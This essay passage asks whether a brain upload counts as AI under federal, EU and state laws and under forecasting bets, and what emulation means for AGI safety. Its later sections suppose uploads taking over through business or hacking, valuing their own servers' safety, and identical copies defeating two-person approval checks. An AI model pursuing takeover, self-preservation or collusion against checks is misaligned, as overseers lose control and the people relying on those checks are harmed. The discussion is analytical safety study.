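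American federal law has two main definitions of AI. Section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019 lists several kinds, including an "artificial system designed to think or act like a human". That describes an upload well, apart from the disputed word "artificial". The other definition, in 15 U.S.C. 9401, covers a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". An upload does this whenever a manager gives it a task. Any objectives it chose for itself would also be human-defined if a court regarded it as human.

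None of these definitions mentions brain emulation, and their drafters were probably thinking of ordinary software. The American ones mainly determine which government programmes and duties apply to a system. The European one could affect the upload more directly, because if the company used the upload to screen job applicants, the Act's rules for high-risk systems would require a human overseer to be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This is a sensible precaution for a program with no feelings, but if the upload is conscious, it gives one employee the power to switch off another, although the company could switch the upload on again.

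### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that corporations, ships and municipalities already qualify. Under the theory most legal scholars accept, a legislature could make the upload a legal person simply by giving it rights or duties, though some American states have already ruled this out.

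In 2022, Idaho became the first state to bar personhood for artificial intelligence. The section of the Idaho Statutes titled *Personhood Status* also covers nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", all of which "shall not be granted personhood". It doesn't define artificial intelligence, so a judge would have to decide whether the upload was one. A lawyer for the upload could also argue that she didn't need the state to grant her personhood, because the accountant had been a person since birth and the upload was still her. That argument depends on whether she survived the scan, which is unresolved.

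The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) prohibits governmental entities from granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence or recognizing that it has legal personhood. Liebman explains that these entities include the courts and the legislature. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, sued to overturn the law under Utah's constitution.

In Tennessee, proving that an upload isn't AI would not make it a legal person. A law that took effect as a public chapter in April 2026 excludes artificial intelligence, "a software program" and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person", according to the summary in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. An upload is a software program under any theory of its mind. If Tennessee's homicide laws protect only persons, deleting an upload would not be homicide there.

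Ohio's bill would go further still. It covers any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", "regardless of non-legally defined classifications such as artificial general intelligence", so whether an upload is an AGI would have no legal effect in Ohio. State law would treat all AI systems as "nonsentient entities for all purposes". The bill had not left its House committee by August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*.

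| Law or bill | Does its wording cover the upload? | Does it matter whether the upload is AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably | Yes |
| Section 238(g) | Yes, if the upload is "artificial" | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Yes, at least when someone gives it a task | Yes |
| Idaho, 2022 | Unclear, since the section has no definition of AI | Yes, unless a court calls the upload an inanimate object |
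| Utah, 2024 | Probably | Yes, unless a court calls the upload an inanimate object |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Yes | No, because it is software |
| Ohio's House Bill 469 (pending) | Yes | Only in the bill's own broad sense |

Suppose the scan destroyed the accountant's brain, and her upload started work in Columbus after the bill passed. The upload could not keep her savings or the house it remembered buying, stay married to her husband, or become a director of the firm. Anything it earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing or running it.

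The politicians behind these laws had other concerns. Liebman reports that Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and a planned brothel staffed by robots. Utah's sponsor worried about environmentalists who wanted personhood for rivers. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists, among the reasons for the bill, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run chatbots for office.

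A drafting mistake in Idaho shows how easily such a law can cover something by accident. The first draft denied personhood to "animals". Nichols soon changed this to "nonhuman animals", apparently because she had realised that people are animals. The first draft could also have taken personhood away from corporations, so the new version protected them as well. Nobody has had a reason to check whether these laws cover uploads by accident.

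The sponsors of laws against AI personhood might have excluded uploads anyway. Utah's sponsor, Walt Brooks, told colleagues that "a person is a human entity", and he probably meant a member of the species. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that the states with these laws have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. Legislators who base personhood on species rather than psychology would count an embryo as a person but not an upload.

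More states may follow. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws of this kind, and reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The count includes North Dakota, but Liebman notes that its legislators removed the ban before passing their bill and left only a general definition of "person". James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that in September Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky representative, proposed a law that would bar AI from being considered a person and stop people from using it to avoid criminal liability.

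The worry about liability is reasonable. If the upload were a legal person and solely responsible for its mistakes, the company could blame it for a fraud, and the clients would be left suing a program with no money. But employers are already liable for much of what their human employees do at work, and those employees are still legal persons. A legislature could make the company liable for what the upload does without taking away the upload's savings.

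A later legislature could repeal such laws, or could give emulations and AIs personhood together, a possibility Muzyka considered in 2014. The Regulatory Review therefore slightly overstates its objection that these laws settle the question of AI personhood permanently. But an upload could not vote for the repeal or go to court to ask for it.

### Bets that need to tell uploads from other AI

Forecasters also have to classify uploads, because money may depend on it. Hanson has bet more than once that emulations will matter before other kinds of AGI do. In an early bet with Joshua Fox, Hanson treats emulations as one kind of AGI and asks which kind will "dominate first". The bet is settled when non-biological general intelligence of at least human level first controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. If emulation-based AGI controls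 more of that power than other AGI does, Fox owes Hanson whatever $3,000 invested in an S&P 500 fund on the day of the bet has grown to. Otherwise Hanson owes Fox the same amount.

A few days later they added a test for borderline cases. The judge decides whether the actual systems are closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to the sort of general algorithm that appeared in AI journals at the time. The accountant's upload is almost exactly such an emulation. A neuromorphic system that borrows the layout of the cortex but none of its individual connections is somewhere in between, and two honest judges could disagree about it. The bet is void if it becomes too hard to say whether AGI is based on emulation.

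Hanson bet on emulations because complex systems that have adapted to their surroundings, such as languages and legal codes, are very hard to replace from scratch. Human minds are like this, and the economy has adapted to them, so he expected machines that could inherit the detail of human minds wholesale to have an advantage. The success of language models counts against his bet but only partly against this reasoning, because they did inherit a great deal of human detail, though from people's writing rather than their brains.

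Hanson's later bet with Matthew Barnett is about whether em-like or AI-like automation will contribute more to GDP. Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, describes it as a bet on whether ems will come before de novo AGI. Those two bets could have different winners, because the first ems might arrive before de novo AGI but be too expensive to employ, and so contribute almost nothing to GDP. Comparing contributions to GDP also requires a rule for mixed cases. If the accountant's upload supervises fifty AI agents that do the bookkeeping, it isn't obvious how much of the firm's output is em-like. By October 2024, 71 forecasters had given Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning.

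In another Metaculus question, 85 forecasters put the chance that human mind uploading will have happened by five years after AGI at 4.5 percent. The question makes sense only if AGI can arrive without uploading. If an upload counts as AGI and the first AGI happened to be an upload, the answer would already be yes when the five-year period began.

Uploads also complicate averages. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that America's real GDP per person would rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at some point before the end of 2033. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) count "human beings only" in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Suppose a country of 100 million people gains 20 million uploads who each produce as much as an average resident.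 Then

$$\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{biological people}} = \frac{120}{100} = 1.2 \qquad\qquad \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{people and uploads}} = \frac{120}{120} = 1$$

In the first calculation, growth is 20 percent and MacAskill's side wins $240,000. In the second, growth per head is zero and his side loses $60,000. The parties plainly meant "human beings" to exclude chatbots, but anyone who thinks an upload is a human being wouldn't read the phrase as excluding uploads. The neutral arbiter provided for in their terms would have to decide. Metaculus avoids the problem by asking two questions about world GDP per head after AGI, one that counts only biological humans and one that also counts digital humans.

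### Whether an upload keeps its source's values

An upload's safety depends largely on what it would want. Chalmers expected human-based AI to inherit the basic values of its human sources, but he thought less basic values might differ because an emulation's situation is different. For example, someone who cares about self-preservation might care more about the safety of servers after uploading. He also noted that people might adjust an emulation's values after starting it. Still, he thought human-based AI was unlikely to end up very far from human values, whereas a system built from scratch could have almost any values.

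In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon presents emulation as part of a larger strategy for safe AGI. Salamon argues that a powerful enough mind pursuing most goals would make changes that killed everyone, and that designing an AI to avoid this is like threading a needle. Emulations are a "relatively known quantity" by comparison. People already know roughly how humans behave, so they could work out precautions before the technology arrived.

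Emulations could also give safety researchers more time. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb, and ran its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, those researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Computers would also seem to them to improve more slowly, which would help them keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

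The 4,000 years are less useful than they sound, because safety researchers also need to train large models and study the results, and a month-long training run would last 82 years for them. The extra time would help most with mathematics and planning.

Salamon says emulation "is not a stable state". Uploaded researchers could design de novo AGI faster than biological ones, so a world with emulations would build it unless somebody stopped the research. Before de novo AGI arrives, one person's copies might take over through business or hacking. Competition could also gradually remove human values if employers found ways to keep job skills and drop the rest of a personality. Salamon thinks emulation probably improves the odds of a good outcome but is unsure whether anyone could make it happen before de novo AGI.

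Human values also offer less protection when the person who holds them can be copied. The accountant is honest, perhaps partly because other people check her work. Many firms require two employees to approve a large payment, so that one can catch the other's dishonesty or carelessness. If both approvers are copies of the accountant, the firm loses most of that protection, because they have the same weaknesses and probably trust each other completely. Many people in history behaved decently until they had power over others, and nobody has yet had the power of a thousand loyal copies. Salamon acknowledged this side of human values by showing a picture of marching soldiers.

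### Three pathways and the risk of stopping halfway

Eth compares emulation with the two other types of AGI, de novo and neuromorphic, and agrees with Bostrom that the neuromorphic type is the most dangerous. It would be messier than a designed system, so it would be harder to give it the values we choose, and it would lack the compassion that comes with copying a whole person. Eth expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as systems become more similar to a human brain. Safety falls at first as they become messier, then rises steeply as they become close enough to a person to have a person's values. The accountant's upload is at the top of the curve, but heavy editing could move it back towards the bottom.

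Eth and Bostrom disagree about whether emulation should come before de novo AGI. Bostrom argues that de novo AGI will eventually be more powerful, so people will face that dangerous transition anyway, and emulation would only add another one first. Eth replies that the first transition would be fairly safe because brains tolerate small errors, psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and the world already has billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken over. Uploads of intelligent and ethical people could then make the second transition much safer. But Eth concedes that employers might choose uploads for profit instead of ethics, and that fierce competition could lead firms to skip safeguards.

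The larger objection is that the project might never produce an upload. AI developers can use partial results from brain research. If researchers learned how the cortex stores memories, developers could use the method at once, even though nobody could yet copy the accountant's memories of her childhood. Salamon points out that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that all three also speed up brain-like AI. Emulation researchers could also be tempted to fill gaps in a scan with machine learning. This might make the program work better, but each gap filled that way would make it less like the accountant and weaken the reason for trusting its values.

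These arguments fit together in one inequality. Let $r_D$ be the risk of catastrophe if biological people build de novo AGI, $r_E$ the risk from introducing emulation, and $r'_D$ the risk when uploads build de novo AGI. Let $r_N$ be the total risk if neuromorphic AI comes first, and $p$ the chance that an emulation project leads to that instead. Ignoring everything else, the project makes people safer if

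$$(1-p)(1-r_E)(1-r'_D) + p\,(1-r_N) > 1-r_D$$

Bostrom objects that $r_E$ is an extra risk, and Eth replies that $r'_D$ is much lower than $r_D$. With invented figures of 20 percent for $r_D$, 2 percent for $r_E$, 10 percent for $r'_D$ and 30 percent for $r_N$, the project is worthwhile if $p$ is below about 45 percent. But if uploads reduced the risk of building de novo AGI only to 18 percent, $p$ would have to be below about 3.5 percent. So the case for emulation depends heavily on how much better uploaded researchers would be at safety, and nobody has any data on that.

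Eth proposes developing nanoscale probes that record activity inside living neurons, because emulation probably needs them and neuromorphic AI needs them less. The probes could favour emulation over neuromorphic AI, its most dangerous competitor. They would do little about de novo AI, which has advanced greatly since 2017 while human emulation remains far off. Salamon mentions another order of events that now looks more plausible, in which partly controlled AI helps build emulations, which then help build more advanced AI safely. In that case, people would have to trust the first AI before they had uploads to help them.

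### Whether rules for AGI should bind uploads

If safety rules apply to AGI, the company has a reason to call its upload a human mind. Proposals to limit advanced AI often leave open whether they cover uploads. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. It was concerned with systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and didn't mention uploads. The accountant's upload would not meet that description even at 1,000 times human speed. A large team of uploaded scientists running at that speed might, if the team counted as one system.

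Some rules should apply to the upload whatever we call it. The law should limit copying and speed, because a thousand fast copies could do a great deal of harm in a short time even with an ordinary person's values. It should also require regular inspections, scheduled by the time the upload experiences, because a fast upload's values might change a lot between annual visits. Another rule worth keeping is in Ohio's bill, under which calling a system "aligned" would not excuse its owner when it caused harm, so the company could not escape liability by arguing that the woman it scanned was honest.

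Other rules suit de novo AGI better. A limit on training computation would not cover an upload, because an upload comes from a brain scan. A rule that allowed regulators to delete any AGI that failed a safety test could kill someone, if the upload is conscious and the principles of non-discrimination are right. A rule that allowed them to pause it would be better, because they could reverse a mistake. A long pause would still harm the upload. If regulators stopped it for ten years, it would feel no time pass, but it would miss ten years of its sister's life.
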